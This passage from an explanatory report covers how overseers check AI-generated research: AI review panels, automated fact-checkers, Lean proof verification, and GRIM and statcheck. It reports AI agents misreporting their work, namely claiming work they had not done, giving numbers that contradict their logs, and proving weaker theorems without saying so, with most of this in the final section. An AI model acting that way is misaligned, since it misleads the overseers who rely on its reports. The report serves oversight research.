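Verified quotations explain much of the difference because they give the judge part of the missing reference. In experiments, Kumar and colleagues showed that a few relevant sentences can be almost as useful as a whole source. For a new conjecture or a forecast, the debaters have no authoritative text to quote, but they can still give the judge something else to check, such as a counterexample or a short calculation.

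### The nine adjudicators

In December 2026, Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* reported that nine AI systems had read other AI systems' reviews of a paper that a conference had rejected, and all nine had recommended accepting it. When they read the original human reviews instead, most of them agreed with the conference.

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026), by Yuxiang Wei, Jonas Mueller and colleagues, reconstructed the review of 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. Eight models from different families reviewed the papers, considered the authors' replies and discussed their views. Each model agreed with human reviewers about as much as humans agreed with each other. But the eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Even their combined reviews missed 33% to 47%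 of the weaknesses humans raised.

All nine adjudicators disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews. Adjudicators who read the same reviews can all miss what those reviews omit, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than nine separate examinations of the paper would be.

The comparison somewhat favours the human reviews, because the conferences used them to decide which papers to accept. A conference can reject a good paper, and the models get no credit in the main count of missed weaknesses for problems that only they noticed. The study therefore shows that AI panels depart from human judgement in a correlated way, but it does not show how often they misjudge a paper's quality.

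Discussion didn't remove the models' shared errors. After reading each other's reviews, the models gave more similar scores, but these were no closer to the human scores. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more diverse models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. No remedy both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

Newsroom America advises editors who check a story with several models to have each one examine the primary evidence before it sees the others' conclusions. This prevents the models from copying each other, but they can still make the same mistake independently.

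## What can a search of existing sources settle?

An overseer who can't rely on a panel of models can look for evidence in articles, databases and official records. A search works well for checking claims about what those sources contain, but it can settle much less about a new result.

### Checking a text claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so most automatic checkers judge it in pieces:

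1. Split the text into claims that each state one thing.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Search for sources that bear on it.
4. Compare the claim with the sources.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, used a small Llama model for the first two steps. It split models' answers to 85 questions about rumours on Japanese social media into 1,913 claims, replaced pronouns with names, and restored missing times and comparisons. The researchers then collected up to ten pages per claim from approved websites, and three professional annotators compared the claims with the pages. Every verdict applied to a stated date, because "Alice is the CEO of Company X" may be true one year and false the next.

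Suppose claim (a) in the tutoring paper reads "They gained 12 points, twice as many as the others." A checker would split this into the claim that the tutored pupils in the earlier study gained 12 points on its reading test and the claim that they gained twice as many points as its comparison group. If the official looks at the study's results and finds that the tutored pupils gained 12 points and the comparison group gained 8, the first claim is right and the second is wrong.

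Splitting can also hide errors. A biography might combine the lives of two people with the same name. Each fact is true of one of them, so a checker that accepts support from any Wikipedia page will pass every fact, as *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) points out.

### From FActScore to research agents

The method became popular with Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. If a source supports *S* of the claims in a response and does not support the other *N*, the response scores

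*S* / (*S* + *N*).

A model's FActScore is the share of claims in each response that the source supports, averaged over all responses except refusals. ChatGPT scored 58.3% when human annotators checked its biographies against Wikipedia. The formula gives every claim equal weight and assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself. A model could also score 100% by writing a single safe sentence.

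SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added a reward for length. Its precision *P* is the FActScore formula. Its recall *R* is *S*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1, where *K* is the number of supported facts that a reader is assumed to want. The final score is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

or zero if no claim is supported. With *K* = 64, a response with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.625 and a score of 0.70. A single true claim scores only 0.03.

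These older methods do badly on research reports. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared them with newer agents on 621 claims from AI-written reports. Its own agent, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, summarises the documents it finds, and then asks follow-up questions about each one.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Accepted claims that were supported |
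|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | 67.7% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% |

*All checkers except the last used GPT-4.1.*

About 60% of the claims were supported, so a checker that accepted everything would have done at least as well as any of the first four. GPT-Researcher came close to accepting everything, since it also accepted about three quarters of the unsupported claims.

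DeepFact-Eval's lead may be somewhat overstated. Specialists with PhD-level training were right on only 60.8% of hidden test claims when they worked alone, but on 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing evidence from AI agents. DeepFact-Eval was the agent in two of those rounds, so the benchmark's labels may partly reflect DeepFact-Eval's own tendencies.

In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to decide when to search, which pages to read and when to stop. It averaged 70.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 65.0% for GPT-5.4 with web search. Most of this lead came from the three benchmarks that had supplied its training claims. On the other three, it averaged 56.7% and GPT-5.4 averaged 56.1%.

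An overseer should also be careful about applying a checker to a new subject. In Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues' *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), the system that did best on biomedical claims had a macro-F1 score of 0.70 on those claims but 0.31 on climate claims from social media. Macro-F1 gives each type of verdict equal weight.

### Four possible outcomes

Wang and colleagues distinguish four verdicts. An AI-written investment memo in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) provides examples of three of them.

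- *Supported:* The memo gave a company's operating income as $4.5 billion, up 8.5%, and the company's annual report contained the same figures.
- *Contradicted:* The memo stated that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, but the filing included it.
- *Sources in conflict:* Credible sources both support and contradict a claim, with no good way to decide between them. Two equally careful trials of a tutoring method might find opposite effects, for example.
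- *Nothing found:* The memo gave the average purchase as $89.11, but the available documents had no matching figure.

A search reported as "nothing found" has usually still returned pages. Niwa and colleagues' annotators could not settle 29.2% of the claims, although only two of the 1,913 had no page to inspect.

Many scores don't separate these outcomes. *DailyReport* (2026) divides the number of claims verified as correct by the total number extracted, so an unverifiable claim lowers the score as much as a false one. A report full of new findings would score poorly even if they were all true. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) instead labels statements "Right", "Wrong" or "Unknown".

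### When does finding nothing count against a claim?

How much an unsuccessful search should lower an overseer's confidence depends on whether the sources would have mentioned the claim if it were true. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the search = odds before × P(nothing found | true) / P(nothing found | false).

In the FActScore study, a model wrote that Julia Faye had appeared in the film *Cleopatra* (1934), but her Wikipedia page didn't mention the film and the film's page didn't mention her. Suppose Wikipedia lists nine out of ten such roles. A search would then find nothing 10% of the time if the claim were true and nearly always if it were false. Finding nothing therefore lowers the odds that the claim is true by a factor of about ten.

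Claim (e), that the new tutoring method raises scores, is different because if nobody has tried the method before, the search will find nothing whether or not it works. The probability of finding nothing is close to 1 in both cases, so the odds hardly change. The search would be more informative if teachers had used the method for decades under another name, because a large benefit would probably have left some trace.

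The search must also cover everything the question asks about. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. A complete index of the conference's titles can justify answering "no", but the top 20 search results or a complete index of the main track alone can't. The paper also reports that models from three families often treated partial lists as complete when the text only implied that they were partial. Even a complete index of all education research wouldn't settle claim (e), because the claim is about pupils rather than publications.

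Published error rates rarely show how often checkers treat a lack of evidence as proof that a claim is false. SAFE rejected 59% of the supported claims in the DeepFact test, but the test counted contradicted and unsettled claims together, so the figure doesn't show how many SAFE considered false. Huang and colleagues report that checkers of this type often choose "unsupported" when their search fails. *LLMpedia* (2026) gave its judge a rule, with three worked examples, that a missing mention is not a contradiction. Without the rule, judges confused the two and labeled too many claims false.

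Contests show that checkers generally do poorly on unsettled claims. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that no system in the second shared task on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Scores on such claims were also close to zero in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026). A test in which most claims have clear answers can hide this weakness. The models in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) gave a definite verdict on about 90% of claims and often failed to abstain when they should have. They still looked accurate because the search had found the right article for 97% of the claims.

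Checkers also make the opposite mistake, reporting a lack of evidence when they have enough. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examined 34 claims that a small model's checking system had wrongly labelled as lacking evidence. The model had received all the evidence it needed for 33 of them. It abstained in 15 of those cases, and in the other 18 the system's safety rules overrode a definite verdict. One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The model's reasoning correctly rejected the claim but its verdict was "supported", and because the two didn't match, a rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". An overseer who sees "nothing found" should therefore check what the search returned.

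### Too few passages

The solar-cell experiment showed that eight retrieved passages barely help a strong judge check a median over hundreds of papers. Pavlíček and colleagues also limited the judge to eight passages. When they replaced small sets of relevant evidence with full collections of Wikipedia passages or archived web pages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Letting the system search repeatedly did not restore the lost accuracy.

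If the tutoring paper stated that most earlier trials had found a benefit, the official would need a systematic review, or a database from which to count all the trials, to confirm it. A few favourable trials would not be enough.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Newer models rarely invent citations, but a real citation can lead to the wrong paper. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, checked 4,863 citations from three open models that had searched for answers to unsolved biomedical questions. Only 0.7% pointed to a record that didn't exist. One model wrote that COVID-19 vaccines had remained about 91% effective against symptomatic illness. The claim was roughly correct, but its citation led to an eye study that doesn't mention vaccines.

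Jeong then had a language model compare 4,649 of the real citations with the titles and abstracts of the cited papers. The model classified 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. Claude Opus 4.7 classified 10.6% as not supporting it. Using the full text made little difference in a sample of 149, but no medical experts have checked the classifications.

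A technical failure can look like a false claim. Jeong's first attempt counted temporary server errors as missing records, which overstated the number of invented citations more than tenfold. *CompareDR* (2026) gives its checker a rule against this kind of error: "Failed acquisition is not contradiction." The checker must also judge the citation and the fact separately, so the vaccine claim could pass even though its citation fails.

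Results for commercial research assistants vary with the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On a 2026 benchmark based on real user requests, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

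Checkers can also give different results for the same text. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI-generated answers. MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, found no support for 28.8% of them, while a language-model judge found none for 11.0%. Both checkers found no support for the same 8.7% of claims. That overlap is a cautious estimate of the share of unsupported claims, but it isn't a guaranteed minimum because the two checkers could share errors.

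### Sources that copy one another

Ten pages that agree are much weaker evidence if nine of them copied the tenth. Their errors then have a correlation of 1, so they count as one source under the formula for effective votes.

AI-written pages can make copying harder to notice because they often cite real sources. Jeong had a model write reference answers for the biomedical questions. Nearly all of the cited sources existed, but model judges found that about 74% did not support the claims. If someone published such answers online, a checker could mistake them for independent, well-sourced evidence.

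Alansari and Luqman warn that retrieval-based checks are highly sensitive to source quality. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tests an extreme case by giving research agents fabricated files alongside access to public sources. An agent fails if its report adopts the files' false conclusion, but not if the report only quotes or questions that conclusion.

Restricting the search can help. Niwa and colleagues accepted only 1,397 web domains, chosen with outside institutions such as Japan's newspaper association. In *OpenFC*, Wang and colleagues excluded pages published after the claim. In the tutoring example, a date limit would stop news stories about the agent's paper from counting as confirmation of it. But it would also exclude later criticism, so the official should look for that separately. Neither restriction shows whether two approved sources relied on the same press release.

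### What a search establishes about a new result

No source contains claim (e), but a search can check what the agent used to reach it. The official can find out whether the reading test suits the pupils' age, whether the statistical method works with only 20 pupils, and whether a journal has retracted the earlier study. A serious error in any of these could undermine the claim, but the claim could still be wrong if all three were sound. To confirm that the mean of 3.47 came from a real analysis, the official would need the agent's own files.

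A search may also show that someone has already tested the claim. A large, careful trial of the same method that found no benefit would be strong evidence against the claim. An earlier paper with the same finding would support it, but would also mean the agent's result isn't new.

One such paper can be enough to show that a result has already been published. It is much harder to show that no such paper exists, because earlier researchers may have used a different name for the method. If the official finds no earlier confirmation or refutation, further searching won't show whether the method works. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for DeepFact-Eval, which can compare claims with existing literature but can't run a new experiment.

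## What can be verified about a new proof?

A proof contains the evidence for its theorem, so an overseer can check a new theorem that a literature search can't confirm. If each step follows from the assumptions, earlier steps or known theorems, the theorem is true whenever its assumptions are.

A theorem can have many valid proofs, and a reader can check each one without comparing it to a model solution. For example, one person may prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even by writing them as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, which add up to 2(*a* + *b* + 1). Another may prove it by going through the possible last digits.

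Readers can still overlook a bad step. The models in the Olympiad experiment could read every line of the solutions, but without a reference they often disagreed with the experts. To make such errors easier to find, an overseer can have a model check small pieces of the proof separately, or have the proof translated into a language that a computer can check.

### Checking a written proof in pieces

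*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes an AI agent that splits a proof into small deductive steps and writes out each one in more detail. For each step, the agent lists the earlier statements used, the theorems taken from elsewhere, and routine facts such as rules of arithmetic. It marks a step as verified only if the detailed argument works and every outside theorem has a proof or a precise source. To mark a step as flawed, it must name a false statement or an invalid inference, then re-examine its own objection. Other steps stay open. The agent accepts a proof once it has verified every step. It rejects a proof if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive attempts.

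Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written proofs for First Proof, a set of questions from mathematicians' own research. Experts considered 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16.0 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8.0 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
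| Sun's agent | 8.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |

*Averages over three runs. To catch an invalid proof, a method also had to identify a faulty step.*

The agent caught all 10 invalid proofs, while each simpler method passed at least one. But overall it was no more accurate than reading one sentence at a time, because it rejected one more valid proof. Ten invalid proofs are too few to establish that the agent rarely misses an error, since an agent that misses one in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or gaps, though Sun suspects the model's training may have included online material about First Proof.

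The agent rejected three valid proofs because they relied on unstated conventions. One proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero, but specialists assume they are positive. An author can fix such a gap by stating the assumption, so the objection is useful even though the proof is valid.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module separately, assuming the results it uses from other modules are correct. A final step determines which objections are serious.

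In one Olympiad solution, an earlier result showed that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The model found the error by comparing the lemma's argument with the exact result it relied on.

Barkallah and colleagues also used proofs from a later round of First Proof, in which expert referees had found 24 errors across 16 proofs. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with the modules and 54% without them. About three quarters of the errors it reported matched a referee's, with or without the modules. On 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, a smaller model found about 90% of the wrong steps either way, but it wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps with the modules.

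Long research papers were harder to check. The smaller model checked 100 papers whose authors later disclosed an error and missed roughly 40% of the known errors with either method, even after eight runs.

### A false theorem inside valid steps

One invalid proof that all three of the simpler methods in Sun's test accepted was meant to show that a certain kind of geometric space cannot exist. It calculates a number *L*, which describes a symmetry of the space, in two ways. The first calculation gives 1 or −1. The second starts from a correct formula,

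χ(*Y*) = ½[χ(*X*) + *L*],

where *X* is the space, *Y* is the space that results from merging each point of *X* with its partner under the symmetry, and χ is a version of the Euler characteristic. The proof adds that χ(*X*) = 2χ(*Y*), because *X* covers *Y* twice. Substituting this into the formula gives *L* = 0, which contradicts the first calculation and appears to complete the proof.

The doubling rule is correct for shapes made of finitely many pieces. For a polyhedron, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. A shape that covers another twice has twice as many of each, so its Euler characteristic doubles. But *X* has infinitely many pieces, and the rule does not hold in general for such spaces. The later steps follow correctly from the rule. When a model wrote out this step, it confirmed that *X* covers *Y* twice and put 2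 into the formula without checking whether the rule applied to *X*. A checker is more likely to notice the problem if it must find a source or a proof for the rule.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for three First Proof questions. They found unjustified premises in all eight, but no confirmed invented citations. In one proof, the model called a false equivalence between two probability measures "a fundamental result" without citing a source, then reasoned correctly from it. A citation checker can't catch such an error because there is no citation to look up.

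Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a tool that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and asks a model whether the claim needed justification. It caught the problem in four of the eight proofs. The other four mostly used a real theorem or formula where its conditions did not hold, without any such phrase. The sample is small and the model is old, but the results show why an overseer must check that a theorem's conditions hold as well as that the theorem exists.

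Sometimes a model solves an easier problem than the one it was given, without saying so. Every step of its proof may still be valid, so the overseer has to compare the theorem the model proved with the one it was supposed to prove. This is necessary even when a computer checks the proof.

### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A part of Lean called the kernel does the checking. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the axioms the proof uses.

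Those axioms are themselves assumptions. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Mamino, 2026) cites the known result that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly if a certain extension of standard set theory is. The extension adds infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals, a kind of very large infinity.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, therefore lists four questions to ask about a proof, especially if AI wrote the code:

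1. Does the statement in Lean match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

### Matching the statement to the theorem

The post illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. A careless Lean version covers all *natural* numbers:

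for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

Lean compiles this statement, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than zero fixes it.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, because Lean would reject every attempt. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the Lean version covered only exponents that are multiples of 4. Fermat had an argument for that case, so a correct proof would compile, but it would not establish the full theorem.

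On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, and it withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena. The three withdrawn papers had none, and they contained a sign error that a completed Lean proof of their results would have exposed.

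For around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main result, so the mismatch is a problem mainly for readers who treat the presence of Lean code as confirmation.

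*The Footprint Moved*, from Artificial Wasteland, a website written by an AI model, describes the same kind of mismatch on a much smaller scale. It applies the four questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

### The definitions behind a short statement

An overseer may have to read a lot of code to understand even a short theorem. The classification of finite simple groups is an example. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Under the classification, every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

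The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a complete Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

To state the theorem, the code must define every family and every sporadic group. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, the Lean library that human experts review. The definitions come instead from an AI-generated library, and Xena counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that are crucial to the statement. The kernel can check what follows from the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, but not whether that definition describes the group mathematicians call the Monster. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups.

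Xena describes the existence of the proof as the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If someone had defined the Monster wrongly, the real Monster would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would compile. This argument is weaker for a definition that is too broad, because every finite simple group would still be on the list even if it included groups that don't belong there.

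Mathematicians can also test a definition by proving known facts from it. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the sporadic groups and proves in Lean that each is simple and has the right number of elements. Proving that the definitions behind Axiom's theorem describe the same 15 groups would be strong evidence that those definitions are correct.

The project also exposed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, but Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the literature. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that one published argument had a problem and that they used a different one. Their Lean proof therefore supports the theorem, but not every argument in the original articles.

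### Code that compiles but proves nothing

Even compiling the code can be difficult. The Xena post describes running out of memory while compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeding only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Its author also ran the code in an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete files.

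Code can also compile without containing a full proof. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing argument, and a programmer can add an axiom that asserts whatever is hard to prove. The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called Comparator. According to the tool's page on Lean Reservoir, the user supplies one file with the intended theorem, another with the proposed proof, and a list of permitted axioms. An AI system then can't make its task easier by changing the theorem or adding an axiom, provided the overseer wrote or checked the first file.

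The fourth question became urgent in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even, and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof because of a bug in its kernel.

A second checker, nanoda, also accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that nanoda had an unrelated bug. Its developers had already fixed that bug, but Kumar's project had been checked with a version from the week before. Lean's developers wrote a fix for their own kernel within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the problem.

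After the incident, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI cybersecurity model had helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. These examples came from a deliberate search for bugs, but they show that a second checker can help.

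Checkers can share mistakes, just as language models do. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developer had carried over that part of the official design. Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a proof with all of them. One of these kernels, con-leche, has a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, provided the underlying set theory is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the remaining worry for con-leche's developers is a bug in the compiler or other software that runs it.

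### A correct theorem with a wrong written proof

A paper can contain a wrong proof even if its Lean version is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give the example of the polynomial

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1,

which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a false proof that factorises it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, but *p*(0) is 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the proof into Lean. The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned code that compiled. The theorem was right and so was the Lean proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

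Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with its Lean code. The paper proves that some solutions blow up in finite time. One lemma bounds a function's derivatives in terms of another function's derivatives that are four orders higher. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five extra orders, so it proves something weaker. A second estimate differs in both its bound and its method of proof.

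Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and other experts on Lean write that there seems to be little doubt about the main result, though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. A mathematician can therefore use the main theorem with confidence. Someone who wants to use the stronger lemma has to check its written proof or have it formalised separately.

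### What is left to judge

With a formal proof, the overseer only has to judge the statement and its definitions, apart from the small risk of a bug in the checking software. For the classification of finite simple groups, this means reading about one line of definitions for every 7,700 lines in the project. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that about ten hours of classes were enough to learn to check AI-written formalisations of his own papers. An overseer who doesn't know the mathematics would probably need more help.

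Someone still has to decide what an ambiguous sentence in ordinary language means. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving such ambiguity is in general harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve for every input. Their result concerns the worst case, so translation may still work well for many papers. Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. As the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

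Arguments about the world usually depend on premises that logic can't establish. A researcher may argue that a tutoring method will probably work in a second school because it worked in the first. Lean could check this argument only if someone added an assumption connecting the two schools, and the overseer would then have to judge that assumption from evidence.

The mathematical bound in claim (c) of the tutoring paper is easier to formalise. Suppose it limits how far the mean of 20 ratings between 1 and 5 is likely to fall from the mean that the pupils would give in the long run. If the ratings are independent, a standard inequality puts the probability of a difference of at least one point at no more than

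2 exp(−2 × 20 × 1² / 4²) ≈ 0.16.

If the agent supplies a Lean proof, the official can run it through Comparator and ask a mathematician to read the statement. The mathematician should check, for example, that the statement covers ratings from 1 to 5 and not from 0 to 1, and that it lists independence as an assumption. Nobody has to read the proof itself. But Lean can't establish that the real ratings were independent. If the pupils discussed the tutoring before they rated it, they may have influenced each other's opinions, and the true probability could be higher than 16% even though the theorem is correct.

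## What can be verified about a new research result?

Unlike a proof, a paper about an experiment only describes its evidence. The pupils, measurements and program runs are outside the text. An overseer can check a new research result in four ways, which become more expensive in roughly this order:

1. test whether the reported numbers are possible;
2. trace the numbers to the run that the paper describes;
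3. repeat the run and compare the results;
4. conduct an independent study with new data.

A false finding can pass the first three checks. Only new data bear directly on whether the finding is true.

### Numbers that cannot be right

In claim (b) of the tutoring paper, the agent reported a mean of 3.47 from 20 whole-number ratings, which must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so 20 whole-number ratings cannot have a mean of 3.47. The official can therefore prove, without seeing any data, that claim (b) contains an error.

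Nick Brown and James Heathers published this check in 2017 as the GRIM test. If *n* people each give one whole number, a reported mean is possible only if some whole number divided by *n* rounds to it. Possible means of 20 ratings are 0.05 apart, so only 20 of the 100 pairs of decimals can occur. An agent that made up the decimals at random would fail the test about 80% of the time. With 100 or more pupils, every mean with two decimals is possible, so the test can't detect a made-up one.

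The test doesn't show which number is wrong. The mean could be correct and the number of pupils wrong if one pupil left the form blank, because 19 ratings that add up to 66 have a mean of 3.47.

A program called statcheck does something similar for significance tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Psychologists usually report it with a test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. Those two numbers determine the p-value, so statcheck can recalculate it. Suppose a paper compares two groups of ten pupils and gives the result as *t*(18) = 2.00, *p* = 0.03. The correct two-sided value is 0.06, which is above the usual threshold for significance, 0.05. The researcher may have used a one-sided test, which does give 0.03, without mentioning it.

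Such inconsistencies are common in papers by human researchers. A study that ran statcheck on roughly 250,000 p-values found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers (recounted in Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., *Beyond fabrication*, 2026).

An agent can pass both tests with invented data. A mean of 3.45 would have passed the GRIM test even if the agent had not asked a single pupil. The official needs the agent's records to detect this.

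### Conditions that any acceptable paper must meet

An agent that does its research on a computer can leave its code, logs and result files. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare agents' papers with such records, using conditions that scientists had set in advance.

Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published any of these follow-ups. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails. Another was to replace a rule-of-thumb formula in a simulation of atoms with one based on physical principles.

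The researchers couldn't write an answer key because nobody knew the results. Instead, the scientists stated what a follow-up paper would have to do to be acceptable. Claude Opus 5 turned their criteria into rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits. The conditions were of three types:

- *Integrity:* the paper must describe the work truthfully. For example, every number must match an entry in the logs.
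- *Completeness:* the agent must supply all the required files, such as a plan dated before the final tests.
- *Sufficiency:* the work must meet the scientist's standard, for example by outperforming an existing method.

A list of necessary conditions can replace a model answer because a scientist can often recognise a worthless study without knowing what a good one would find. A physicist who doesn't know how much noise a method tolerates still knows that the agent has to test it at several noise levels. In symbols, let *A* be the set of acceptable papers and *C*ᵢ the set of papers that meet condition *i*. If all *k* conditions really are necessary, then

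*A* ⊆ *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₖ.

A paper must therefore meet every condition on the list to be acceptable, whatever its result, but it may still be unacceptable for a reason that is not on the list.

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a task description that included every condition, so no agent failed because of a hidden requirement. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted any agent that stopped before it considered its work complete, for up to five rounds. GPT-6 Astra then graded each of the 135 papers four times. A condition counted as met only if it passed at least three of the four gradings.

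No paper met every condition, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity. In 90 papers, the description of the work didn't match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't. Only two papers presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into the code.

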